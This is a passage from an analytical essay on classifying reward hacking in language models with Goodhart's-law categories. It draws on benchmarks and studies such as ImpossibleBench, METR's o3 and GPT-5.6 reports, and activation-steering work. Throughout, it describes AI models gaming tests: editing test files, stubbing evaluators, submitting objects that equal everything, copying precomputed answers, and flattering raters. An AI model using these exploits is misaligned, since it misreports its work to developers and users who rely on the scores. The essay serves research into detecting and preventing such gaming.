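Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training with verifiers, because the models without such training, including GPT-4o, produced none. For OpenAI's models, they had to assume how the company had trained them. GPT-5 mini at low effort and two Olmo 3 models also produced no shortcuts, although they list all three as trained with verifiers. A later version of the larger Olmo model, trained with verifiers for longer, produced 13.

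A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed objects. With the original check as the reward, both scores rose together until around step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

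Steady doubling of a rare habit could produce the sharp split at step 250 without a change of regime. If the model listed labels in one response out of 1,000 at the start and the rate doubled every 25 steps, it would be only 1.6% after 100 steps but over 25% after 200. An extremal explanation would be stronger if the shortcut had been practically absent at the start and training had created it. A modest sample can't establish that, since finding no shortcuts in 1,000 responses is still compatible with a rate of about 0.3%. Quality also stopped improving but didn't fall, so the two scores alone don't identify a mechanism.

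### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured hacking on tasks where an honest pass is impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. One version altered a single expected answer, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore violates the specification, so in the formula s is zero, the hacked share is 100%, and the pass rate measures h directly.

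In tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of the tasks with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems with one altered answer.

Zhong and colleagues identify four types of exploit: editing the tests, special-casing the tested inputs, changing how the program compares values, and recording earlier calls so that the same input can return different answers. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four types. Test editing may need a causal explanation that special-casing doesn't, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish between them.

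The rate also depended heavily on conditions unrelated to the verifier's errors. On the self-contained problems with conflicting tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, hiding the tests reduced hacking to near zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. So h depends on these conditions as well as on the model and the test suite.

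A contradictory task is unlike the tasks that test suites are meant to check, but the experimenters created the contradiction, so a high pass rate doesn't show that optimization led the model into that situation. The results also don't measure how often models hack ordinary tasks, which have an honest solution. Some models may have treated an altered test as a correction to the specification, despite the instructions. All the models Zhong and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier.

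### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, reward hacking disrupted a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When run on these tasks with METR's standard software, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested.

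Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR tested the model on over 100 coding tasks, and that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as successes, it was over 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

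The first two figures come from the same attempts, so the difference between them comes entirely from counting accepted errors. To see how it can get so large, suppose a model solves a long task honestly 20% of the time, cheats successfully 50% of the time, and fails otherwise. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, which moves the task from well below the 50% line to well above it. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 40%, but that figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how the model would have done on those attempts if it hadn't cheated.

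### Current rates

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from MIRI, is the most recent overview. It cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It also cites a study by the coding-software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

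These two percentages aren't comparable. The METR figure counts attempts to hack, whether or not they succeeded, while the Cursor figure is a share of passes. That makes it closer to a hacked share, though how close depends on the goal. A retrieved solution that repairs the software is an accepted error if the goal is to measure the model's ability, but not if the goal is working code.

The evidence on whether more capable models hack more often is mixed. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models, while the SpecBench benchmark found less hacking in more capable models. The formula would lead us to expect results in both directions, because greater ability raises s, which lowers the hacked share on a given task, but may also raise h by making more exploits available. Developers also give stronger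 models harder tasks, where s is low again. Rogero reports that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start again on harder variants.

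## Causal and adversarial Goodhart: acting on the measure itself

Writing a program that special-cases its tests and editing the tests can both produce a pass, but only editing the tests changes the measure. The regressional and extremal models cannot represent this difference because both assume that someone chooses among responses using a fixed measure. Causal Goodhart allows for an intervention on the system, and adversarial Goodhart allows for a second agent.

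### Choosing a state or changing it

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and relies on a metric. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold and keeps every state of the world whose metric reaches it. This is selection, which leaves the states unchanged, whereas intervention changes them. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many in one area alters the wind, so the model no longer applies there, even if it was perfectly accurate before.

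The difference is easy to calculate for answer length. In the earlier example, length L and quality V each had mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and an extra standard deviation of padding lowered quality by 0.2. So

E[V | L = 1] = 0.5

E[V | do(L = 1)] = −0.2

where "do" means that someone sets the length instead of observing it. Choosing a longer answer brings better quality with it, but padding an answer doesn't.

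Best-of-n only selects among answers, so it can't produce causal Goodhart. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* applies the label more loosely. Gao and colleagues imagine that informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and that a reward model learns to score length. They say selecting on this score would produce longer answers that are no better. But answers selected for length would still tend to be informative, unless the policy learned to pad them.

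Manheim and Garrabrant list three interventions that can break a metric:

- Shared cause: the regulator acts on something that drives both the metric and the goal. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two correlated tests may both rise, but one test will probably predict the other less well than before.
- Intermediary: the regulator sets a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. The metric can then rise while the goal stays where it was.
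- Metric manipulation: the regulator sets the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. The students have learned nothing more, and the grades no longer show who has learned what.

### A changed grade and an edited test

The score of a program y is U = T(y), where T is the test suite. An honest programmer raises U by improving y. A model that edits the test file instead replaces T with an easier suite T′ for which T′(y) = 1. This closely matches the teacher who changes the grades, because the score rises but the program does not improve.

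Special-casing does not change T. The three tests of the list function in the introduction give correct results for the inputs they cover, but none covers [3, 5], where the special-cased version fails. The score is accurate but covers too few cases. If T is edited, the score may no longer measure performance on the original cases at all.

Two further checks would distinguish them.

| Submission | Tests as the model left them | Original tests restored | New tests of the same task |
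| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working program | pass | pass | pass |
| Special-cased program | pass | pass | fail |
| Broken program with edited tests | pass | fail | fail |

Special-casing might still count as causal Goodhart of the intermediary kind. A working algorithm normally causes correct outputs on the tested inputs, and those outputs cause the pass. A special-cased program supplies the outputs without the algorithm. This reading treats writing the program as an intervention. If we instead treat the program as one of many the model might have written, choosing it is selection, and the regressional and extremal models apply. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions don't determine which description is right for a model that both writes programs and learns from their scores.

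Some exploits fall between editing and special-casing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes three exploits by OpenAI's o3. In a programming contest task, the model replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported success, which is clearly metric manipulation. In another case, it left the scoring code intact but submitted an object that redefined equality, so that comparing it with the correct answer always returned true. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that copied the answer the scorer had already calculated and disabled the step that made the timing accurate.

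Whether such a case is manipulation depends on what counts as part of the measure. *Multi-step SWE* makes a similar division in practice. To prevent tampering with the grader, its verifier rebuilds the program from source code and stops the model's processes before calculating the reward. The paper lists passing checks without doing the work as a separate problem. For instance, a Lua interpreter could pass many tests by never reporting a failed assertion, so the designers added programs that must stop with an error. These programs close a gap in test coverage that protecting the test files would not have closed.

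Manheim and Garrabrant treat the teacher example as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent whom someone else is regulating. A developer who edits tests to improve a reported score acts as the regulator, while a model that edits them during training is a regulated agent, provided that it counts as an agent at all.

### Misaligned agents and cobra effects

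Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive. In the case without an incentive, which they call adversarial misalignment, the agent applies its own selection, knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric.

In their formula, the regulator's metric is U = V + X, as before, and the agent has its own goal W but selects for W·X. If V, X and W are independent and standard normal, W and W·X are uncorrelated over all states, because a high product can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. The agent's choice therefore serves its goal only because the regulator selects afterwards. If the regulator keeps only states with U ≥ 2, about 8% of them, X averages 1.32 among those states, so a high product nearly always means a high W, and the correlation between W and W·X rises to 0.87.

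A language model would fit this pattern if it gave certain responses because it expected training to reinforce them. This condition is demanding, and the usual cases of padding and special-casing can arise without that expectation.

When a regulator gives an agent an incentive based on the metric, the result is a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive changes the agent's goal from W to W + U, where U is the metric. In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only adds selection pressure, which worsens regressional Goodhart or causes extremal Goodhart.

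Reward training resembles this model whichever signal the developer uses. The developer is the regulator, the reward is the incentive, and the trained model behaves as if U had been added to whatever it was already disposed to do. This is an inference from the definitions. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but that alone doesn't show that the model wants a high score. Still, if the cobra effect is enough for the adversarial label, the label covers both flattery learned from a reward model and special-casing learned from a test suite, so it doesn't explain why they differ.

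Editing a test file resembles the normal form of the cobra effect, because the developer assumed that the tests would stay constant and the model changed them. Giving hidden instructions to an AI judge would similarly interfere with a learned signal. Soft gaming looks more like the non-causal form, since training pushes harder and harder toward answers that score well while the reward model stays the same.

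The match with soft gaming is imperfect. Length is a cause of a biased reward model's score, so a model that learns to pad its answers is changing a cause of the metric that the developer may have overlooked. Read literally, the definition makes this a normal cobra effect. The comparison is easier to defend for a model that only changes how often it gives each kind of answer it already gave.

### What "adversarial" requires

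Calling a model adversarial in any sense stronger than the cobra effect should require that it had a goal of its own that differed from the designer's, and that it chose its action because of how the proxy works. A bad outcome alone is not enough to show this. In the earlier example with three possible responses, hacking could take over even though the three adjustable numbers had no goals.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues described adversarial Goodhart as active manipulation of the proxy and wrote that their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They also warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. Their definition requires manipulation but doesn't mention a separate goal, so it is closer to the second condition than the first.

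Later work gives fairly good evidence that some models can recognize an exploit as a violation. After o3 planned to copy the scorer's precalculated answer, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted. METR also tried adding different instructions to one task, running each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists, with real-world consequences, the model still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs.

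A model's answer after it has acted doesn't establish what it considered beforehand. METR's review of o3's reasoning provides some evidence about that, because in each flagged chain of thought METR examined, o3 discussed the exploit much as it did in its output. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat an evaluation as a game in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. The attempt gained nothing, but it is better evidence of how the model chose its action than a successful exploit found by accident would be.

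Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how a model's recognition of hacks developed during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose test harness had three known weaknesses. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and classified its reasoning about them. Between steps 40 and 200, the share of hacks it defended as correct solutions fell from 82% to 14%, and the share it acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%.

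At step 40 of an illustrative trace, the model submitted an object that equals everything, apparently believing that this solved the problem. At step 140, it submitted the same kind of object but wrote that this was not a solution and that the tests would accept it. Both submissions get the same score and do the same harm. Only the second meets the condition that the model chose the action because of how the proxy works, so the label can't be determined from the code alone.

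When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the harness's three weaknesses and continued training, hacking concentrated on whichever one was left, reaching 49% to 61% of responses after 60 steps. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit increased. The continued reinforcement learning could produce this apparently strategic shift by itself, because it favours whatever still earns a reward. A better test would be to tell a finished model that the grader had changed and see whether it switched exploits without further training. Hiding the tests is a weaker check, because it removes the model's opportunity to exploit them as well as its reason to.

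Another part of the experiment tested the difference between knowing how to hack and actually hacking. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the model's ability to recognize and explain exploits barely changed. After they restored the faulty reward, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time. The experiment used known exploits on coding tasks, and AI judges did most of the scoring, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

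Evidence of a separate goal is much weaker. METR points out that its evaluations give the model no reward, so cheating there is presumably carried over from training, where it earned reward. Either a habit or a goal could carry over in this way. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games and found that a model that had hacked one game almost always hacked again in later games of the same session. That fits a persistent goal, but the model could also have been repeating what was already in its context. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate of hacking for all five models tested, though not to zero.

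Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Breaking Bad*. They used stories about tasks going well or badly, with no examples of hacking, to find a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks how badly a task is going. In their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, the activations moved further along this direction over about ten turns before the model edited a test it had been told not to modify. On one impossible task, the unaltered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of this direction reduced cheating to 39% of runs. The model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

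So recognition alone didn't determine whether the model cheated, and something like pressure could explain the result without a standing goal. The finding is not uniform, since in GPT-OSS-20B the same kind of measurement distinguished hacking from honest success but not from honest failure. In one test of Gemma, the instructions left it unclear whether opening a competitor's file was allowed, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found no clear sign in the model's reasoning that it considered this wrong. An evaluator who counted every opened file as adversarial might therefore be counting some misunderstandings.

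Flattery could meet both conditions in principle. A model would have to recognize that a plan is bad, expect the rater to reward praise, and praise the plan for that reason in pursuit of some aim of its own. METR expects models to behave similarly wherever a judge replaces a programmatic reward, trying to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wants. One sign of such flattery would be that a model praises a bad plan when it believes an approving user will score the answer, but criticizes the same plan when it believes an expert will. A model that flatters everyone does not show this pattern. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is based on the mix of rewards, which could produce flattery even if the model had no picture of its raters.

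### Krakovna and Kumar's classification

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar examined the same four labels by asking at which stage of the design process a specification goes wrong. They start with what the designer wants, then consider the best proxy available in the chosen form, the proxy the designer actually writes, the code that implements it, and the resulting behaviour, each of which can differ from the one before it.

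| Where the gap opens | Goodhart type | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the designer's wishes and the best proxy of the chosen form | Regressional | No reward function of that form captures the goal exactly |
| Between the best proxy and the one written | Extremal | A boat in a racing game circles to hit the same targets repeatedly |
| Between the written proxy and the running code | Causal | An agent alters its reward function so that it also rewards rocks instead of only diamonds |
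| Between the running code and the behaviour | None assigned | Unsafe exploration |

This scheme separates the two forms of hard gaming. Editing tests is tampering, which is causal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, and special-casing fits this definition. Krakovna and Kumar place specification gaming under extremal Goodhart, as a change of regime. On their classification, special-casing is extremal even though it scores no higher than an honest program.

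Soft gaming is harder to classify. The scheme calls a preference for length extremal if a better reward model of the same kind could avoid it, since the fault then lies in the proxy the developer produced, and regressional if no such model could. Fein and colleagues removed most of the length bias from existing reward models, which favours the extremal label. They did not manage this with flattery, but one failed correction doesn't show that every reward model of that kind must have the bias.

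The scheme also classifies a simple case differently from Manheim and Garrabrant. Suppose a developer fits the best possible straight line to a curved relation between length and quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, a type of extremal Goodhart, whereas Krakovna and Kumar treat the gap between the goal and the best straight line as regressional. Krakovna and Kumar acknowledge that a poor choice of form could have extremal effects and say they are unsure about this distinction. They are also unsure where adversarial Goodhart belongs, since an adversary could exploit any of the gaps.

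### Whether causal structure changes the strength of the effect

A developer can misunderstand the causes without producing causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant say that if a regulator misunderstands how the metric and goal are connected but only selects, the result is regressional or extremal Goodhart, and *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* makes the same point. Under selection, the causes matter only through their effect on the joint distribution of U and V. Two systems with the same joint distribution give the same average results under best-of-n, even if quality causes length in one and a third factor causes both in the other.

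The causes can still affect how much harm selection does, because they help determine whether error depends on quality. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a system that learns without taking causal structure into account can end up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. Their formalism distinguishes a confounding factor, a "cascading" structure adapted from earlier work, and a new structure they call "mirror confounding". This fits the other 2025 result by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the link between error and goal could reverse the effect of a heavier tail. Neither result implies that causal Goodhart is always stronger than regressional Goodhart.

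How a system collects its data matters too. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton built a simple example in which a variable is correlated with the objective but doesn't reliably cause it. The correlation misled an off-policy learner, which can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, but not an on-policy learner, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour.

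Training on a learned reward model combines both kinds of data. The language model learns from its own new responses, so it correctly learns that padding raises the score. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, in which longer answers may have been better for reasons unrelated to length. The causal mistake is therefore in the reward model, and fresh samples from the language model won't correct it unless someone also judges their quality. A test suite isn't learned from correlations, so it can't make this mistake, and its errors come instead from what its author left untested or open to editing.

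## Do people assign the four labels consistently?

A Goodhart label can predict a failure only if people can assign it before they know the outcome. People who know the same facts about the signal and the starting model should also choose the same label. People agree fairly well on the simpler question of how much a response is a hack. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five co-authors rated 120 responses on an ordered scale without seeing the reward, the training step or each other's ratings. On average, two raters gave the same rating 85% of the time, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120 responses. Raters who hadn't worked on the study might agree less.

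Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the four Goodhart labels. A critical blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, suggests sorting a large set of known examples, partly to test the categories. The closest thing to evidence is one writer's attempt to apply all four labels to a single proxy.

### One case under three labels

*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* uses agreement as its example of a proxy. Two people who start out disagreeing and end up agreeing are probably reasoning and communicating well. But someone who pursues agreement for its own sake can get it in other ways, such as gaining power, because people tend to agree with their boss. The writer first classed this case as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and invited readers to argue for extremal.

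The labels were hard to assign mostly because of questions about what the people involved intend. Employees who fake agreement to please a manager are clearly adversarial. But a well-meaning manager may notice that speaking forcefully brings agreement, and do more of it. The writer felt this was regressional, because the manager had only "found a noise variable". In both cases the manager sees more agreement but no better reasoning, so looking at the proxy and the goal isn't enough to choose a label. A model that flatters its raters raises the same problem.

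The writer also found that regressional examples turned into extremal ones when exaggerated. For example, people who share your background will agree with you more than their reasoning deserves, and an identical copy of you would agree even more. The writer considers these the same type of error, with a very large difference in degree, but keeps both labels because only a warning about the ordinary version is useful advice. That is a reasonable basis for keeping two labels, but it doesn't show that there are two mechanisms.

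A reader who replied to the post proposed a sharper rule, under which a regressional signal stops working as soon as someone optimizes it, while an extremal one works until it reaches very high values, so no signal can be both. The reader's regressional example was an empty inbox, which is a decent sign that someone has dealt with their messages until they set up a filter that deletes all incoming mail. Under Garrabrant's definitions this is causal Goodhart, because the filter empties the inbox without the person dealing with the messages.

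### Length, agreeableness and empty tests

Researchers who study reward hacking also use the labels inconsistently. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate both extremal Goodhart (longer answers stop being better beyond the training range) and causal Goodhart (informativeness makes answers both longer and better).

Both descriptions can be true of the same reward model, and a developer could check each before training. The developer could look at the lengths of the compared answers to see where the data end, and pad some answers without changing their content to see whether length itself makes raters prefer them. If both checks come out positive, both labels apply but their predictions differ, because Gao and colleagues expect an eventual decline from extremal Goodhart but not from causal Goodhart.

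They also describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In the simplest regressional model, noise correlates with the score because it is part of the score, but it has no causal connection with quality. They treat this as a special case of a feature that correlates with quality without producing it. On that view, someone who calls a preference for length regressional hardly disagrees with someone who calls it causal. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart keeps the two labels distinct because it requires an action that changes the system.

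Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the labels to coding agents. They mainly present a small network that detects hacks in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which AI agents attempt command-line tasks. They place four of the collection's 11 exploit categories under Goodhart labels and give everyday examples of each label. Two of these examples describe nearly the same failure but have different labels. In the extremal example, a user asks for maximum test coverage, and the agent writes tests that run every line but check none of the logic. In the causal example, a user asks for unit tests as a sign of correct code, and the agent writes tests that pass without doing the careful work that normally comes with good tests.

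| Behaviour | Label | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers longer than those in the training data | extremal | Gao and colleagues |
| Longer answers, where informativeness explains both length and quality | causal | Gao and colleagues |
| Tests that cover every line but check no logic | extremal | Belenky and colleagues |
| Tests that pass without the usual work behind them | causal | Belenky and colleagues |
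| Agreeing with ambiguous requests instead of questioning them | adversarial | Belenky and colleagues |
| Reading the expected outputs from the verifier's code | adversarial | Belenky and colleagues |
| Gaining agreement through power | adversarial, causal, regressional, adversarial | *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* |

The extremal and causal labels for the two empty-test examples could easily be swapped. Coverage is also a symptom of careful work rather than a cause of it, so the first example could be causal. An agent could write thousands of unit tests, far more than any programmer would, so the second could be extremal. The labels seem to depend on how each request is worded, since the resulting test files might be identical.

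The adversarial examples include both soft and hard gaming. Agreeing too readily is soft gaming, which is usually classed as regressional. Belenky and colleagues call it adversarial because they treat the training signal as the adversary, but Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an agent with a goal, and a signal isn't one. Reading the expected outputs fits that definition better, though not perfectly. Terminal-Wrench's creators obtained the hacked runs by adding to the prompt a passage that encouraged hacking, so the agents may have had no aim beyond following it.

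### Definitions that depend on the outcome

Some of this disagreement comes from changed definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of regressional Goodhart requires no change in the relation between proxy and goal. Belenky and colleagues define it as a correlation that holds in the training distribution but degrades under optimization pressure. Their example is a request to make a program fast, which is compatible with good engineering until the agent optimizes speed so hard that nobody can maintain the code.

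That definition is closer to the original extremal type, and closer still to the 2018 paper's account of Goodhart effects in general, in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. So the word originally named one mechanism and now covers nearly all of them.

Belenky and colleagues call a failure extremal if, past some threshold, more optimization makes the true outcome worse. People can apply this definition only after they have seen the outcome get worse or predicted it by some other means. This almost guarantees that the definition fails the first test, and the same is true of the rule based on whether a signal fails at once or later. The definition and the rule would also both reclassify the earlier example of a rare grader fault from regressional to extremal.

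The original definitions are easier to apply because they refer to things a developer can examine in advance, namely the range of past data, the causal links and the agents involved. Sometimes these rule a label out, as best-of-n rules out causal Goodhart. The original extremal label is harder to assign because it depends on which features define the range.

### Objections to the taxonomy, and a defence

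*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes three objections, the most serious being that regressional Goodhart may not be an instance of Goodhart's law. Suppose that taller people are better at basketball on average, all the way up the scale, but height predicts ability imperfectly. A coach who selects by height won't get the best player, but height is as good a guide among the tallest candidates as it was before. The measure is still good, and the statistical regularity still holds. The post suggests reserving the term “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect measure.

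This objection holds for the model with independent normal error, in which each extra point of score brings the same extra quality. The correlation within the selected group falls, but the post treats this as a side effect of the narrow range of scores, not as what Garrabrant meant. The objection is weaker when the error has a heavy tail, because expected quality then falls back to its starting value and the proxy stops being a good measure, even though the population hasn't changed. The regressional label therefore covers some cases that arguably aren't Goodhart's law and some of the worst cases of it.

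Another complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. The author later accepted the category but wanted to divide it, and the suggested divisions are relevant to hard gaming. One covers a reward whose maximum lies somewhere the designer didn't foresee, which describes special-casing fairly well. Another, called corrupted information, covers an agent with so much influence over reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than doing the work, which describes an edited test. Using "adversarial" for both hides this difference, which matters because restoring the original tests catches edited tests but not special-casing.

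The remaining objection is that regressional and extremal Goodhart have statistical definitions, while adversarial Goodhart is defined by the presence of an agent. This difference makes it hard to prove that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The author mostly accepts this because no single formalism seems able to cover Goodhart's law. The mismatch still explains much of the confusion over labels, because knowing that an agent exploited a proxy doesn't tell us whether it exploited noise, an unfamiliar range or a causal gap.

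David Manheim, who co-wrote the taxonomy, replied to the post that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial type as less clear than the others. In later work he concluded that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes how a failure came about, and one of the other labels describes the failure itself. A model's flattery could then be both adversarial and regressional, and it would be a mistake to choose only one label.

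The taxonomy's best defence is that Manheim and Garrabrant never promised one label per case. They wrote that the forms "often occur together". Gaming a reward through response length can be both extremal and causal, so two researchers who label it differently may each be right about part of the failure. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* is a good example of how the list can help even when a label remains uncertain. Its writer couldn't decide how to classify the case of power but still found the exercise clarifying, especially the causal category, which grew into a long list of mistakes in three groups.

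If this defence is right and most cases involve several mechanisms, then the common reading that soft gaming is regressional and hard gaming is extremal can only mean that one mechanism contributes more than the others in each. Testing that would require measuring each mechanism's contribution, and the constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to their curves don't separate the contributions.

### A typology based on the designer's mistake

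*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz, 2025) presents an alternative that Mateusz credits to a colleague at Convergence Analysis. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about causes. In the basic case, an intervention affects the target, and the target affects a measure. The designer can be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), the form of a relation (function), or how the chance elements are distributed (randomness). Treating a curved relation as a straight line is an error about function, and preparing for accidents as if very severe ones were much rarer than they are is an error about randomness.

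The typology also classifies cases by when the belief went wrong. It may have been false from the start, true at first but out of date by the time of the intervention, or true until the intervention made it false. Combining the two classifications gives nine types.

Mateusz presents structure, function and randomness as steps in learning a causal diagram, where each step depends, at least roughly, on getting the previous one right. Two people classifying a failure could work through the steps in order and label it by the first mistake they find. Garrabrant's list has no rule for choosing a label when a case fits several.

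It is less clear that the typology would separate soft gaming from hard, because both can involve a structural mistake. A reward model might treat length as a cause of quality when informativeness causes both, and that mistake is present from the start. When a model edits its tests, the developer's mistake was to assume that only the program could affect the result, but the model's own action made that assumption false, so the two cases differ in timing rather than in the type of mistake.

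Special-casing is harder to classify, because when the developer's mistake occurred depends on whether the starting model already special-cased some of its programs. This is the same choice as the one between regressional and extremal. Mateusz also concedes that, strictly speaking, an intervention can't change a causal diagram, so if one seems to, the diagram left something out. By that standard, even the edited test could count as a mistake from the start.

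The typology's translation of the old labels adds another meaning of "regressional". Mateusz maps it to a direct link from the intervention to the measure, bypassing the target, which is close to what Garrabrant called causal. He argues for this mapping because an intervention can't affect the random components of such a diagram. But best-of-n raises the average error of the chosen response by selecting among responses, without changing any of them. This kind of selection has no obvious place in a framework where people act by setting variables. The post lists reward hacking among the topics for further work.

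### Cases on the wrong side of the line

Even consistent labels would not justify assigning one to learned reward models and another to programmatic verifiers, because each kind of signal can produce both kinds of gaming. The gibberish that earned high scores from a reward model makes no attempt at a task, so it can't be soft gaming. Belenky and colleagues found a similar weakness in their detector by searching directly for short token sequences that it would score as clean or as hacked. Changing one token in a sequence built to look clean raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 87.7%. No language model learned to produce these sequences, but a learned scorer can evidently have errors as abrupt as any fault in a test suite.

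Training can also produce hard gaming of a learned signal. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) studied summarization under a learned reward and counted a summary as hacked if it lacked conciseness, included irrelevant material or merely repeated the original text. This description covers both soft and hard gaming on the same task, because a wordy summary is still a summary but a copy of the original isn't.

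Gao and colleagues mention an older case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. It is their example of labellers choosing what only looks right, a source of error their own experiment leaves out. A reward model that reproduced those judgements perfectly would still reward the fake grasp.

An example of soft gaming against a program is just as easy to construct. Suppose a verifier passes a report only if it reaches the right figure and contains at least 1,000 words. A model that can do the job well in 600 words will learn to add 400 words of padding, much as it would under a reward model that favours length. The type of signal still matters, because this verifier stops rewarding length at 1,000 words, while a reward model with a steady preference for length would keep rewarding every extra word. A developer could predict that difference from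 the two scoring rules without deciding whether padding is regressional, causal or extremal.

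## Do the labels predict which remedies work?

Garrabrant gave advice for each of his four mechanisms, so the taxonomy makes predictions about remedies that experiments can check.

| Mechanism | Garrabrant's advice |
| --- | --- |
| Regressional | Keep choosing the highest score, but look for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal |
| Extremal | Optimize less, and stop before reaching cases unlike those behind the proxy |
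| Causal | Select among existing cases instead of changing them, or first check that the proxy causes the goal |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret, or make it so simple that an adversary has little influence over the result |

He doubted that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary, and he suggested the very simple proxy only for lack of a better idea.

Regressional and extremal failures call for conflicting remedies. If the failure is regressional and the noise is normally distributed, a higher score still means a better response on average, so a developer who holds back optimization gives up quality. If the failure is extremal, holding back is the remedy. So if soft gaming is regressional and hard gaming is extremal, developers should optimize fully against a reward model and cautiously against a test suite. They do roughly the reverse, since training on human preferences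 usually includes a KL penalty, while training on a verifier, according to Li and colleagues, often uses little or none.

### What a KL budget buys

A KL penalty depends only on how far a model has moved from its starting point, not on what it does differently. Suppose the starting model uses some exploit in 1% of its answers. Raising that share to x costs

x · ln(x/0.01) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/0.99)

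nats, which comes to ln 100, or 4.6, if the model uses the exploit every time. Suppose also that the lengths of its answers follow a normal distribution. Making every answer δ standard deviations longer costs δ²/2 nats, so the same 4.6 nats would pay for a shift of about 3 standard deviations.

| KL budget | Share of answers with the exploit | Or: shift in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 nats | 100% | 3.0 standard deviations |
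| 2.3 nats | 64% | 2.1 |
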